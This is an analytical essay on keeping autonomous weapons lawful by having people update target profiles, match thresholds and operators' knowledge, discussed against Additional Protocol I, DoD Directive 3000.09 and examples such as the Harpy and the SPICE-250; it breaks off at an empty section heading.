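# Keeping autonomous weapons lawful by having people update what they know about targets

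## How autonomous weapons recognise targets and what the law requires

An autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without further human action once a person has activated it. It strikes whatever matches a target profile, which is a stored description such as a shape, a heat pattern or a radar signal. One proposal for keeping such weapons within the law of armed conflict is that people work with the system and regularly revise these descriptions, the thresholds at which a match counts, and what the operators know about the objects concerned. This process is called updating. Whoever decides what information the system holds about its targets is a human in the updating loop, whether or not anyone also approves each strike.

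Autonomous weapons were in use before the debate about them began. The lawyer Aurel Sari notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the US Navy has operated the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that detects and fires on incoming missiles by itself, since 1980. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote the law of war, defines autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). Even a landmine meets this definition, because nobody decides on the particular footstep that sets it off.

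The ICRC reports that armed forces generally use autonomous weapons other than mines against missiles, military radars and warships, in places where there are no civilians or where barriers keep them out, and that an operator nearly always watches and can intervene. Machine learning is now widening the range of things these weapons can recognise. People may therefore want to use them in more places, such as on roads, where a stored target description that was good enough over open sea may not be adequate.

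### From sensor to strike

A commander using an autonomous weapon chooses a kind of target, but the time and place of the strike depend on what the sensors detect, whereas a soldier firing an ordinary artillery shell chooses both. Richard Moyes drew this distinction in *Target Profiles*, a 2019 discussion paper for Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. His model of the process has three parts (sensor, analysis and force), though it helps here to split the analysis in two.

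The sensor measures something physical, such as heat, light, sound, weight, movement or a radio signal. Software then scores how closely the reading matches the target profile. People set the threshold beforehand for how close a match must be. If the score reaches that threshold and any other conditions are met, such as the weapon being inside its permitted area, the weapon strikes. Otherwise it keeps searching or does nothing.

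A landmine does all of this with a spring. In Moyes's illustration, an anti-personnel mine goes off under anything heavier than 10 kilograms, while an anti-vehicle mine needs more than 150 kilograms. The profile and the threshold are the same number here. The weakness of this method is that a small child or a goat also weighs more than 10 kilograms.

More elaborate profiles have the same weakness in a milder form. A profile stands in for the target, and Moyes describes it as always only an approximation of what its makers intended. Suppose a commander wants to hit enemy armoured vehicles with a weapon that detects engine heat, which buses also give off. A very narrow profile avoids the buses but may also miss some of the armoured vehicles. A crude profile catches more of both, so the commander has to control the surroundings much more tightly. Raising the threshold likewise makes the weapon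 miss more genuine targets, while lowering it lets more things that merely resemble a target qualify. In Moyes's view, a commander needs to know everything that can be expected to trigger a strike, including things nobody meant to hit, but not the sensor values.

Much of the targeting therefore happens before launch. People decide which class of object the weapon may attack, build the profile that represents the class, and set the required level of certainty. The machine then determines whether a particular object belongs to the class. Sari emphasises this division, which matters for the updating proposal because the human choices he lists are the ones that updating revises.

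### The Harpy and the SPICE-250

Public accounts of two Israeli weapons show how widely target matching can vary. Most of the information in these accounts comes from the manufacturers, so it is better evidence of how the weapons are designed than of how well they perform.

The Harpy is a loitering munition, a cross between a drone and a missile, that circles over an area looking for air-defence radars to attack. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, calls it "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget" in the sales brochure IAI's *HARPY* (2025). According to Sari, operators program a search area before launch. The weapon then flies there, orbits, detects radar emissions, compares each signature with a library of known hostile systems, and dives on an emitter that matches. No one confirms the match or needs to know beforehand where the radar is. A mission can last up to nine hours, according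 to a seller's page, Palladyne AI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, so the library may be several hours old when the weapon attacks.

Rafael's SPICE-250 is a winged bomb with a camera, which an aircraft can release up to 100 kilometres from the target. The bomb navigates without satellites by matching its camera's view of the landscape against stored terrain data. According to the defence publisher Janes, a longer-range version attacks fixed targets in a similar way, by comparing the live image with reference data in its memory. For moving targets, Rafael announced automatic target recognition in June 2019. Users load three-dimensional models of the targets they want to find, and deep-learning software, which learns distinguishing features from example data, picks out a particular convoy, for example, from other traffic. In C4ISRNET's *Israel's Rafael integrates artificial intelligence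 into Spice bombs* (2019), the company's Gideon Weiss adds a caveat relevant to updating, that recognition is more robust when the data better represent the real target.

Whether the SPICE-250 is an autonomous weapon depends on how its owner uses it. In standard use, the pilot selects the type of target in flight and assigns a target to each bomb. The bomb then homes in either by itself or with a person in the loop, as Valpolini reported in *Rafael unveils new Artificial Intelligence and Deep-Learning technologies in SPICE-250* (2019). In the longer-range version, automated mission planning can assign the targets instead, according to Defense Advancement's *Rafael Extends SPICE 250 Air-to-surface Munition Range with New Turbojet Engine*. A bomb with an assigned target is much like an ordinary guided missile. The group of government experts that has discussed autonomous weapons at the United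 Nations for about a decade would probably not count it as an autonomous weapon, since their draft text of June 2026 excludes systems whose users determine the specific target or group of targets.

C4ISRNET asked Weiss what happens if the bomb cannot find its assigned target. Weiss replied that this was for users to settle through their own policies and rules of engagement, and that automatic selection of a secondary target might be added as an upgrade if customers wanted it. Sari builds a more demanding hypothetical case on the same technology, in which a weapon searches an area for several classes of target at once, ranks the targets it finds and divides the attack among them. The case is useful because the user can change which choices are left to the pilot and which to the weapon.

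The two weapons match different kinds of features, which matters for updating. The Harpy detects the signal of a hostile air-defence radar, and emitting that signal is part of what makes something a hostile air-defence radar. The SPICE-250 matches learned visual features that happen to go with being a missile launcher or a self-propelled gun. Sari calls these proxy features, and whether the weapon selects lawful targets depends on how closely they correspond to the legal category. A library of signals can also go out of date, but even an accurate picture can leave open whether anyone may lawfully attack the object it shows.

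### Approving, supervising and updating

A person who approves each strike looks at the particular object the system has found and decides whether to attack it. The weapon does not strike without this approval, so in this mode it is not autonomous in the sense used here.

Supervision is a weaker form of control. Blanchard and Bruun explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025) that an operator may watch an autonomous weapon and be able to override it, but the weapon can work without the operator. If the operator does nothing, the strike goes ahead. The value of supervision depends heavily on the time available and on having a link to the weapon. For example, the SPICE-250's data link lets a person abort or redirect the bomb until a few seconds before impact.

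Someone who only updates the weapon's target information never reviews individual targets. For example, an analyst might learn that the enemy has brought a new radar into service and add its signal to the library before tomorrow's launch. Her decision affects every strike the weapon makes afterwards, and if she is wrong, there may be nobody later in the process to notice. Blanchard and Bruun make a related point when they compare autonomous weapons with decision support systems, which give commanders information and recommendations. A false identification by a decision support system does harm only if a person acts on it, whereas an autonomous weapon can go directly from identification to force.

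One officer can hold more than one of these roles, and the updating proposal does not rule out having a supervisor or even an approver. The hard questions arise when keeping the weapon lawful depends mostly on updating.

Updating a target profile also differs from letting a weapon rewrite its own profile in flight. In the Article 36 paper, Moyes accepts that profiles may change between uses, provided the new ones are approved for that system and the commander understands them. If a weapon changed its profile after activation, the commander's earlier legal judgement would no longer apply to it.

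### Appearance change and status change

Stored knowledge about a target can go out of date because the object looks different or because the law now treats it differently, and these two causes are easy to confuse.

An appearance change alters how an object looks to a sensor but not its legal status. A tank fitted with extra armour, for example, has a new outline but is still a tank. Weiss was referring to this problem when he told C4ISRNET that recognition, including its updates, must be more agile than the enemy's ability to alter its appearance and tactics.

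An object's status, meaning whether it may lawfully be attacked, can change while its appearance stays the same. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army temporarily requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle can be a military objective while it is used this way. When that use ends, it is a civilian object again, with the same outline and engine heat.

The two changes lead to different kinds of mistake. When a target's appearance changes, the weapon may pass over a lawful target, or the new look may resemble something else in the library. These are matching errors, and someone who studies the results has a fair chance of finding them. When a target's status changes, the weapon can match it perfectly and the strike can still be unlawful. A test of recognition accuracy would not reveal this problem, because the weapon recognised the target correctly.

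### The rules of Additional Protocol I

Most of the relevant law is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions. Neither Israel nor the United States has ratified it, but the ICRC considers its main targeting rules customary law as well, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

The basic rule of distinction (Article 48) requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Article 51(4) also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective. According to the ICRC, a commander who activates a weapon against troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it is making an indiscriminate attack, even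 if a troop carrier happens to trigger it. The rules also protect soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. This is a large part of why the ICRC wants a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and the updating proposal is easier to defend for weapons that target objects.

Article 52(2) sets a two-part test for whether an object is a military objective. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An object that fails either part is civilian. Tanks, warships and military radars contribute by their nature because they are inherently military. A hill may contribute by its location, and a hotel by its use while troops are sleeping in it. Purpose means intended future use,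 as with a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross.

Under the closing words of the test, an object's status can change over time, and what was true of the hotel last week may not be true now. An object that is military by nature must also pass the second part of the test, but its military contribution varies much less from day to day, so a description of it stays legally sound for longer. The ICRC doubts that a general profile could ever capture purpose, since that requires inferring the enemy's intentions from clues that depend on the situation.

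Where there is doubt, Article 52(3) presumes that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not in military use. Article 50(1) likewise presumes that a person is a civilian. Governments differ on how much doubt triggers these presumptions. According to Sari's survey, Britain applies them only in cases of "substantial doubt", Norway asks whether the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain want reasonable certainty, and the United States requires only an honest, good-faith belief based on more than speculation. The experts who wrote the leading manuals declined to set a standard. Sari prefers a sliding standard that weighs the military advantage against the risk posed by a mistake. Whoever sets a match threshold must still pick a figure, but that figure measures resemblance, so even a near-certain match to a lorry does not establish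 who is using it.

Proportionality applies once there is a military objective to attack. Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) prohibit an attack if the incidental harm that attackers should expect it to do to civilians or civilian objects is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" they anticipate. The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 manual gives the example of a munitions factory in its chapter *Basic Principles of the Law of Armed Conflict*. The factory may be so important that the deaths of civilians who work there would not be disproportionate. Casualties among people who live nearby are a more significant factor, and a planner has to weigh them against the expected advantage. A target profile describes the factory but contains none of this information. In the ICRC's view, the person who activates an autonomous weapon must therefore assess proportionality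 in advance for every strike that could follow, across the entire area and period of operation.

Article 57 turns these principles into duties for the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. They must take constant care to spare civilians. They must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances prevent it. Where several objectives offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

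"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible, in light of both humanitarian and military considerations. The word was a compromise. Sari recounts that one version of the ICRC's 1973 draft would have obliged attackers to "ensure" that they had identified the target correctly, and that Britain objected to this as an unrealistic absolute duty. The adopted treaty requires only feasible efforts to identify the target, so a mistaken strike does not in itself prove a breach. But a commander who could have obtained better information with reasonable effort, and did not, may have breached it.

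Article 57(2)(b) also gives attackers a duty to cancel an attack once it is clear that civilian harm would be excessive or that they are not aiming at a military objective. This is fairly simple with a rifle or a crewed aircraft, but with an autonomous weapon it depends on somebody still watching and being able to communicate with the weapon. The ICRC therefore wants designs that let the user intervene or, failing that, a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself. An analyst who hears an hour after launch that a building has gone back to civilian use may have no way to stop the attack.

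### The duty to keep target information current

The updating proposal is based on the legal duty to verify targets. Information about a target must be "timely and up to date", in the ICRC's words, and those responsible must keep collecting and analysing it until the attack is launched and, as far as feasible, while it is under way. The ICRC infers from the duty to cancel attacks that instructions issued in advance are not a sufficient precaution on their own, because that duty would be pointless if everything could be settled beforehand.

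Military manuals put the same idea in more practical terms. The British manual requires commanders to review target lists constantly as information and circumstances change. Sari cites its example of an enemy headquarters that ceases to be a military objective once the formation deploys elsewhere, even though the building is unchanged. He reads the Danish and Norwegian manuals as stating explicitly that it is not enough for a target to be on an approved list, because the listing must rest on sufficiently current intelligence and the attackers must keep reassessing it until they attack. The Norwegian passage also covers attacks on persons, whom the attackers must identify again if they lose sight of them. The idea goes back to the drafting of the Protocol, when the ICRC warned in its 1973 commentary that observations made at the planning stage may prove partly wrong and that circumstances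 may since have changed profoundly.

Sari's examples from these manuals concern particular targets, such as a headquarters or a person, whereas a target profile describes a class. The proposal extends the duty to update from particular targets to classes, and up to a point this is clearly right. A library of radar signals that nobody has checked since the last war is no better a basis for attack than a list of addresses of the same age. But revising a profile is less precise than revising a list of particular targets. A reviewer can strike a single headquarters off a list because its staff have left, but taking a type of vehicle out of a profile removes every vehicle of that type, including those still carrying troops.

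The ICRC and Sari differ on when information about a target has to be current. The timing matters little for artillery, which strikes soon after launch, but a Harpy can strike nine hours after launch. The ICRC holds that the attack begins at activation and that people must have made their legal assessments by then, so it also asks for strict limits on the area and duration of use. Sari holds that the duty to verify the target lasts until the weapon has identified the particular object it will strike. An update made before launch does not by itself satisfy either position if the facts change during the flight.

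## How people update a targeting system

When an enemy brings a new air-defence radar into service, somebody has to notice that its signal is missing from the weapon's signal library, identify the signal, add it, and check that the change hasn't caused errors elsewhere. A camera-guided weapon needs the same work when the enemy starts using an unfamiliar launcher, except that the new information goes into a trained network instead of a list. The early steps are mostly ordinary intelligence work. Published rules focus on testing and approval, so it is easier to say who is responsible for those steps than for the earlier ones.

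### Collecting, labelling and revising

An update starts with analysts, who receive intelligence reports, recordings from aircraft and satellites, and any data the weapons have stored. They decide which reports justify a change. They get less evidence of missed targets than of mistaken strikes. A strike on the wrong object may leave wreckage that somebody investigates, but a weapon that flies past a genuine target leaves no trace unless it recorded what it sensed.

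The analysts then check the report and label it. They need to be confident that the recorded signal came from the new radar and not from, say, a harbour radar a few kilometres away. The label gives the object's identity, where and when the sensor recorded it, and how sure the analysts are of the identification.

A label can also hide a legal judgement. If an analyst labels a photograph of an ordinary lorry "military transport" because soldiers were riding in it that day, engineers will train the network to find lorries of that shape, including civilian ones. This problem hardly arises with tanks. A lawyer who read the labels could catch the mistake at this stage, but a legal review examines the weapon, and the reviewer may never see the labels. In its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) asks states to prevent and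 reduce unintended bias in data sets, but it doesn't specify who should check for it.

Engineers then revise whatever the weapon uses to recognise targets. Adding a signal to a library does not change the other entries, but the new signal may overlap with one that something harmless emits. Retraining a network is riskier because the network uses the same weights for every class of object, so training it on a new launcher can change how it classifies the old ones. Changing a threshold takes the least work, but it affects every kind of target the threshold governs. An engineer can enter the new value, but someone with command responsibility should choose it, because it trades missed targets against mistaken strikes.

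Removing outdated target profiles is as important as adding new ones, but it is easier to forget because an outdated profile doesn't cause missions to fail. For example, if an army sells off a type of vehicle to farmers and builders, the system will still identify those vehicles as targets until someone removes the profile.

### Testing the change

The most detailed public rules on testing are in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, goes through the new text clause by clause in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) and explains what changed and why it matters.

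The 2023 version of the directive is the latest that public records confirm, though a successor may have appeared in the autumn. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the secretary of defense to issue an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review the directive every year after that. In July Just Security still described the update as pending. In August *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives from the Department of War (the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense), gave 25 January 2023 as the date of the current text.

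Under that version of the directive, any weapon changed after its first operational tests must be verified and tested again to make sure its critical safety features still work. Testers look for new operating states, meaning modes such as searching or attacking, and examine how the weapon behaves in each new or revised one. If engineers have changed the rules for switching between modes, the whole system may need operational testing again. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation decides how much retesting is needed. Lowering a match threshold could arguably count as a change to these rules, since the threshold governs when the weapon switches from searching to attacking, but the directive is unclear on this.

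A good test also repeats the cases that the old version handled correctly. Suppose the old version got 970 of 1,000 test cases right and the retrained one gets 980. The new version may have corrected 25 old mistakes and introduced 15 new ones. If most of the 15 are buses that it now mistakes for troop carriers, the update has made the weapon more dangerous. Testers can't see this from the total scores, so they have to compare the two versions case by case.

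They also need a standard for passing. The directive requires the department to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It expressly does not require the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Scharre points out that the old directive referred to measures to "ensure" that systems work as anticipated, while the new one requires "sufficient confidence", a weaker requirement.

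The directive also requires weapons to be updatable. Testers must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram an AI system on new data. Before a weapon enters service, senior officials must verify that this can be done quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The directive does not set a limit in hours or days, and it would be hard to write one that suited both a ship's gun and a munition that can loiter for nine hours.

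There is political pressure to update these systems quickly. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare on 30 September 2026 and called for the United States to develop, test and modify autonomous systems as fast as war changes, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The systems will be tested in realistic exercises and, where possible, in combat. Combat exposes a recognition system to conditions that no test range can copy, but a false match there may have killed someone before testers discover it.

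### Deciding whether lawyers must look again

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but its own directives require such reviews. When people update a targeting system, it is difficult to decide whether the weapon has changed enough to need another review.

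The ICRC holds that states must review a weapon again after any modification that changes its function or effects. For autonomous weapons, this includes any change in functioning that affects how the system selects or engages targets, even if machine learning produced the change. The draft text of the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) sets a higher threshold, under which states "should" review modifications that have a "significant impact" on target identification, selection and engagement, or on the weapon's expected effects. The draft is provisional, and governments have not agreed on what kind of instrument it will become.

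Directive 3000.09 sets out a separate, more detailed test for approval by senior officials. A modified weapon needs their approval again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside what the officials approved before. Scharre calls this addition particularly consequential because it requires new approval and specifies which modifications to look for.

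Adding lorries to a profile that used to cover only tanks should trigger a new review under any of these tests, since the weapon can now attack a class of object that is usually civilian. Adding one more hostile radar to a library that already contains dozens probably does not meet the American or the UN test. The ICRC's wording is harder to apply here, because a new entry does affect which objects the weapon selects. If lawyers had to start the review again for every entry, the library would always be out of date. It is more workable to treat the weapon's function as comparing signals with a library, and to have the original reviewers approve that function together with a procedure for filling the library.

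That reading does not fit neural networks well. A network has no separate list that people can extend without changing the rest, so retraining changes the system the lawyers reviewed. Their approval could still cover a range of retrained versions if someone had specified in advance which targets, places and error rates the range included.

Several small updates, each too minor for a review, can also add up to a weapon very different from the one originally reviewed. The directive offers some protection because it uses the approved weapon, rather than the previous version, as the baseline for comparison. But somebody has to keep making that comparison. A working group can advise on whether a weapon needs senior approval if the part of the department responsible for the weapon asks. The department must also document any finding that a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding.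 It is less clear that anyone must document such a finding for an update loaded two years later.

Several kinds of weapon do not need approval from the senior officials. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend crewed ships or bases against incoming objects when attacks are too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The Phalanx appears to qualify. A weapon like the Harpy would not, because it searches for a general class of target rather than a particular target chosen by an operator. Exempt weapons must still undergo testing and the legal reviews that other directives require.

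The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Since 2023, any one of the officials concerned has been able to request a waiver without the agreement of the others. Human Rights Watch (2023) lists the waiver among the directive's loopholes. It also cites a Pentagon spokesperson's reported statement in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. That statement doesn't cover weapons approved since, but it leaves little public evidence of how the review works in practice, let alone the repeat review after an update.

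Legal review times are seldom public, but a memorandum on counter-drone weapons that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 sets a target. Reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information they need, according to the official release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change" creates a new risk, so here too the outcome depends on how someone classifies the change.

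The same memorandum tells officials to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. This discourages people from blocking requests without good reason, but it may also discourage a reviewer from rejecting an update because of a doubt they cannot yet explain. The memorandum covers only counter-drone systems and does not change the rules on their operational use.

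### Approving, loading and recording

Once the tests and any reviews are complete, someone with authority over the weapon approves the update, and technicians load it. The simplest mistake is to load it on some weapons and not others. A unit may then store weapons with different versions together, and a weapon already in the air keeps the version it took off with. A commander needs to know which version each weapon has.

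Good records make it possible to trace a bad strike to the software version that caused it, and then to the data and people behind that version. The 2023 directive requires data sources that relevant personnel can audit. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a Pentagon software instruction in force since 8 September 2026 also requires teams that use AI to write or test software to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved. A person must also review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. The instruction covers software development and does not mention target profiles, but it will matter for updating them as AI tools do more of the engineering. Without human approval, an AI tool could in effect change what a weapon treats as a target.

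After an update is loaded, somebody must monitor how the new version performs, because the next update draws on those observations. The directive requires a monitoring regime, in place before the weapon is fielded, that can identify changes in the environment, the input data and the way people use the weapon. Monitoring appears to be a weak point. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets. Three of the officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (October 2026).

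Ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, some were at an early stage, and "don't know" may mean that nobody had decided yet. The staffing figures are more troubling, because an updating procedure depends on having enough people to carry it out. The office that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026, with little prospect of filling more.

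### Telling the operators what changed

Loading a new profile changes the weapon, so people also need to update what the operators believe about it.

Suppose a retrained network has become better at telling buses from troop carriers in daylight and slightly worse at dusk. A commander who knows this can launch in the morning. A notice that reports only improved accuracy would give the commander no reason to avoid the evening, and might encourage a launch that people would have been nervous about with the old version. The directive requires training and doctrine that explain a system's capabilities and limitations, and requires the department to review them periodically. The UN draft also calls for training in what the autonomous functions can and cannot do in the circumstances where people expect to use them. The dusk example shows why commanders need a briefing with each update, but neither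 document expressly requires one.

People can also act on new information about targets when engineers cannot retrain the system to use it. Suppose a relief agency buys twenty lorries of the same model that the enemy army uses. Engineers cannot retrain the network by nightfall to tell the two apart, and they may never be able to if the lorries are identical. But an intelligence officer can tell the commander within the hour, and the commander can remove lorries from the permitted targets in that district or decide not to launch. This is the fastest kind of update, and it works by changing the limits on how the weapon is used. It helps only before activation, or while somebody can still reach the weapon.

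Operators' knowledge is also easier to lose, because the crew who knew the reason for an update go home at the end of their tour, while the update stays in the weapon until someone removes it.

Aegis, the combat system on many US Navy warships, can operate in semi-automatic and fully automatic modes. According to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019), a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors reviews the coming mission before each deployment and prepares a set of behaviour packages that the captain can activate. The crew that sets the system's parameters then sails with it. The board adjusts how Aegis responds but does not retrain a recognition model, so this is a precedent for human judgement about local conditions more than for the engineering of model updates.

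### How quickly armed forces make updates

Militaries have the longest experience with this kind of updating in electronic warfare. Combat aircraft carry receivers that compare incoming radar signals with a library of known emitters and warn the crew of threats. Air force specialists reprogram these libraries when an unfamiliar signal turns up, and an urgent correction can take hours or days. The F-35 fighter relies on much larger mission data files, which describe the radars, missiles and aircraft it may meet in a particular region. Building and testing a complete file for a new region has taken many months, largely because describing everything a pilot might encounter is far more work than correcting one entry.

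The closest precedent in machine learning is the US Navy's Project AMMO, which retrains the models that underwater drones use to recognise mines in sonar data. The project reportedly cut the time for an update from about six months to days, which weakens the argument that retraining is inherently slow. Mines are a favourable case, though, because a naval mine is military by nature and remains so. When the software mistakes a rock for a mine, the usual result is an unnecessary inspection.

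An error in an aircraft's threat library gives the pilot a wrong warning, but the pilot may be able to check it against other information. An autonomous weapon has no pilot, so armed forces would need to do more testing before loading a comparable update into one, and perhaps a legal review. If the review takes the ten days allowed for counter-drone weapons, it could take longer than the retraining. Whether retraining, testing and review together are fast enough depends on how quickly conditions on the battlefield change.

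### The mentor proposal of 2019

Feldman and colleagues suggested a way to bring updating closer to the people who use the system. They started from a problem with human approval. If a system ranks the possible responses to an unidentified aircraft and the top option is usually right, users examine the list carefully the first few times and then start selecting the top option without checking it, especially under time pressure.

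As a remedy, Feldman and colleagues proposed that people known to the users, called mentors, train the system within its current deployment and teach it the local rules of engagement. If the system ranked an aircraft as hostile, a user could trace that judgement to the mentor who had taught it. Engineers could later merge what the system had learned in the field into the main model. For systems that act too quickly for people to approve each step, they proposed simulations and wargames slow enough for experts to give meaningful guidance.

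When this system was proposed, according to the paper, the best models needed days of training on huge datasets and could not absorb corrections as quickly as users required. The system had not been built or tested. Project AMMO suggests that slow training is now less of an obstacle. Traceable teachers are still an attractive idea, because an operator who knows which officer a judgement came from, and in which harbour that officer trained, has some basis for deciding how far to trust it where the operator is working.

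Merging the lessons back into a common model is a weaker part of the plan, because rules of engagement are specific to one operation. A mentor in a blockade might properly teach a system to treat unmarked fast boats as hostile, but the same lesson would be disastrous off a coast full of fishermen. Every mentored system would also differ from the version lawyers had reviewed, so a fleet of twenty ships could end up with twenty modified weapons. Users could learn from a mentor's name who taught the system, but not whether the mentor was right. Feldman and colleagues themselves ended by suggesting that regulation and prohibition might be better than building highly capable weapons of this sort.

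### Weapons that change their own profiles

In all these cases a person decides what the weapon will treat as a target. A learning system could in principle revise its own target profile in flight, without that decision. For example, if it detected vehicles with unfamiliar camouflage, it might infer from their movement that they were tanks and start to attack others that looked the same.

The objection is to a weapon that changes its own standard for what it may attack, not to ordinary adjustment during a mission. A missile that tracks a moving ship constantly revises its estimate of where the ship is, but its description of a ship stays the same.

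The military case for letting a weapon update its own target information is speed. An enemy can repaint its vehicles overnight, and the link to the weapon may fail long before any analyst has seen the new paint. A weapon that learned on its own could adapt without a link or a delay, but nobody would be able to correct its wrong inferences. If it mistook civilian lorries under tarpaulins for camouflaged military vehicles, it would learn to identify similar lorries as targets and repeat the mistake.

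The ICRC objects that if machine learning changes how a weapon functions after an attack has begun, the user can no longer foresee when and against what it will apply force. It concludes that such weapons would likely be indiscriminate by nature, which would make them unlawful everywhere, not only in crowded places. It therefore wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Legal review has the same problem, because the lawyers would have approved a version that no longer exists by the time of the strike.

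The word "likely" matters because a weapon that could adjust its threshold only within a narrow band, where engineers had tested every value, would be much more predictable than one that could create new classes of target. The UN draft leaves some room for this distinction. Under the draft, states should ensure that a system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. The draft does not define mission parameters or specify how large a change must be to count as significant. A sensible reading would include the types of target, which the draft elsewhere lists alongside duration, area and number of strikes as things states should limit. Otherwise a weapon could change what it attacks while still obeying every limit on where and when it operates.

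Directive 3000.09 does not expressly ban weapons that learn in use, but its testing rules make them hard to field. Changes to a system must undergo appropriate testing, and nobody can test a change that the weapon makes mid-flight. A developer would have to persuade the Pentagon's testers that earlier tests had covered every change the weapon might make to itself. That is conceivable for a small adjustable threshold, but probably hopeless for a network that retrains itself on whatever it sees.

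Much of the benefit of learning is available without letting the weapon change its own target profile. The weapon can store readings that fit the profile poorly and bring them back or transmit them. Analysts then decide what the objects were, and engineers revise the profile for the next flight. Feldman and colleagues suggested something similar, with separate software that would catalogue enemy behaviour near the limits of what the system had learned. The readings don't improve target recognition on the flight that collects them, so the weapon may miss a few tanks that have been repainted.

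## The view that regular updating can keep these weapons lawful

Lawyers who defend autonomous weapons generally argue that the law of armed conflict governs what people do with weapons, so people can comply with it through the choices they make before launch, as long as those choices fit the facts. Updating keeps the choices in line with the facts, though these lawyers seldom write about specifics such as signal libraries or retraining. Peter Margulies, an American law professor, comes closest to making updating a legal duty, in his 2017 chapter *Making Autonomous Weapons Accountable*. Most of the other defenders provide the legal basis for the view but put less weight on updating.

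### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, arguing that they could not meet legal standards. Within months, two lawyers at the US Naval War College replied in *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013). They based their case on the difference between a weapon that is unlawful in itself and a lawful weapon used unlawfully. A weapon is unlawful in itself if, for example, nobody can direct it at a military objective. Rifles are not unlawful in themselves, even though many people have used them to murder civilians.

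Schmitt and Thurnher accept that existing law prohibits some conceivable autonomous weapons and would severely limit the use of others. For the rest, they hold that whether an attack is legal depends on how people use the weapon. They reject a general ban, partly because it could rule out weapons that would harm fewer civilians than the alternatives.

They also argue that such a weapon always involves human decisions, because somebody has to program its parameters and an operator has to decide to use it in a particular place. On the Phalanx, the parameters include the speed and altitude of an incoming object. Whoever sets them is judging, roughly, that anything approaching the ship that fast and that low is a missile. That judgement may be excellent in mid-ocean but poor in a strait beneath an airport's approach path. A crew that sails from one to the other with the same settings has made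 a new legal decision, even if nobody realised it.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) criticise a Dutch proposal that located human control in the planning of an attack. They object that this leaves the weapon unrestrained after launch and is of little help with targets of opportunity, which nobody has identified when the weapon takes off. The usual reply is that planners can restrain the weapon in other ways. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists three kinds of control that diplomats in Geneva now widely recognise: control over the weapon's parameters, over the environment of use, and through human interaction with the weapon during use. Updating belongs mostly to the first kind, so its defenders still need to rely on the others when nobody has seen the target yet.

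A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog about international law, answers a more sweeping version of the objection, from a critic who assumed that programmers would need to prepare a response for every possible situation in war. The post replies that this is impossible and that the law does not require it. Under the law, people must use the weapon lawfully given what they know when they deploy it. This answers the demand for omniscience well, and it makes it very important that people's knowledge is up to date at launch. It does not settle what they owe to civilians five hours later, when the duty to cancel an attack may still apply but they can no longer reach the weapon.

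### Distinction as a duty of attackers

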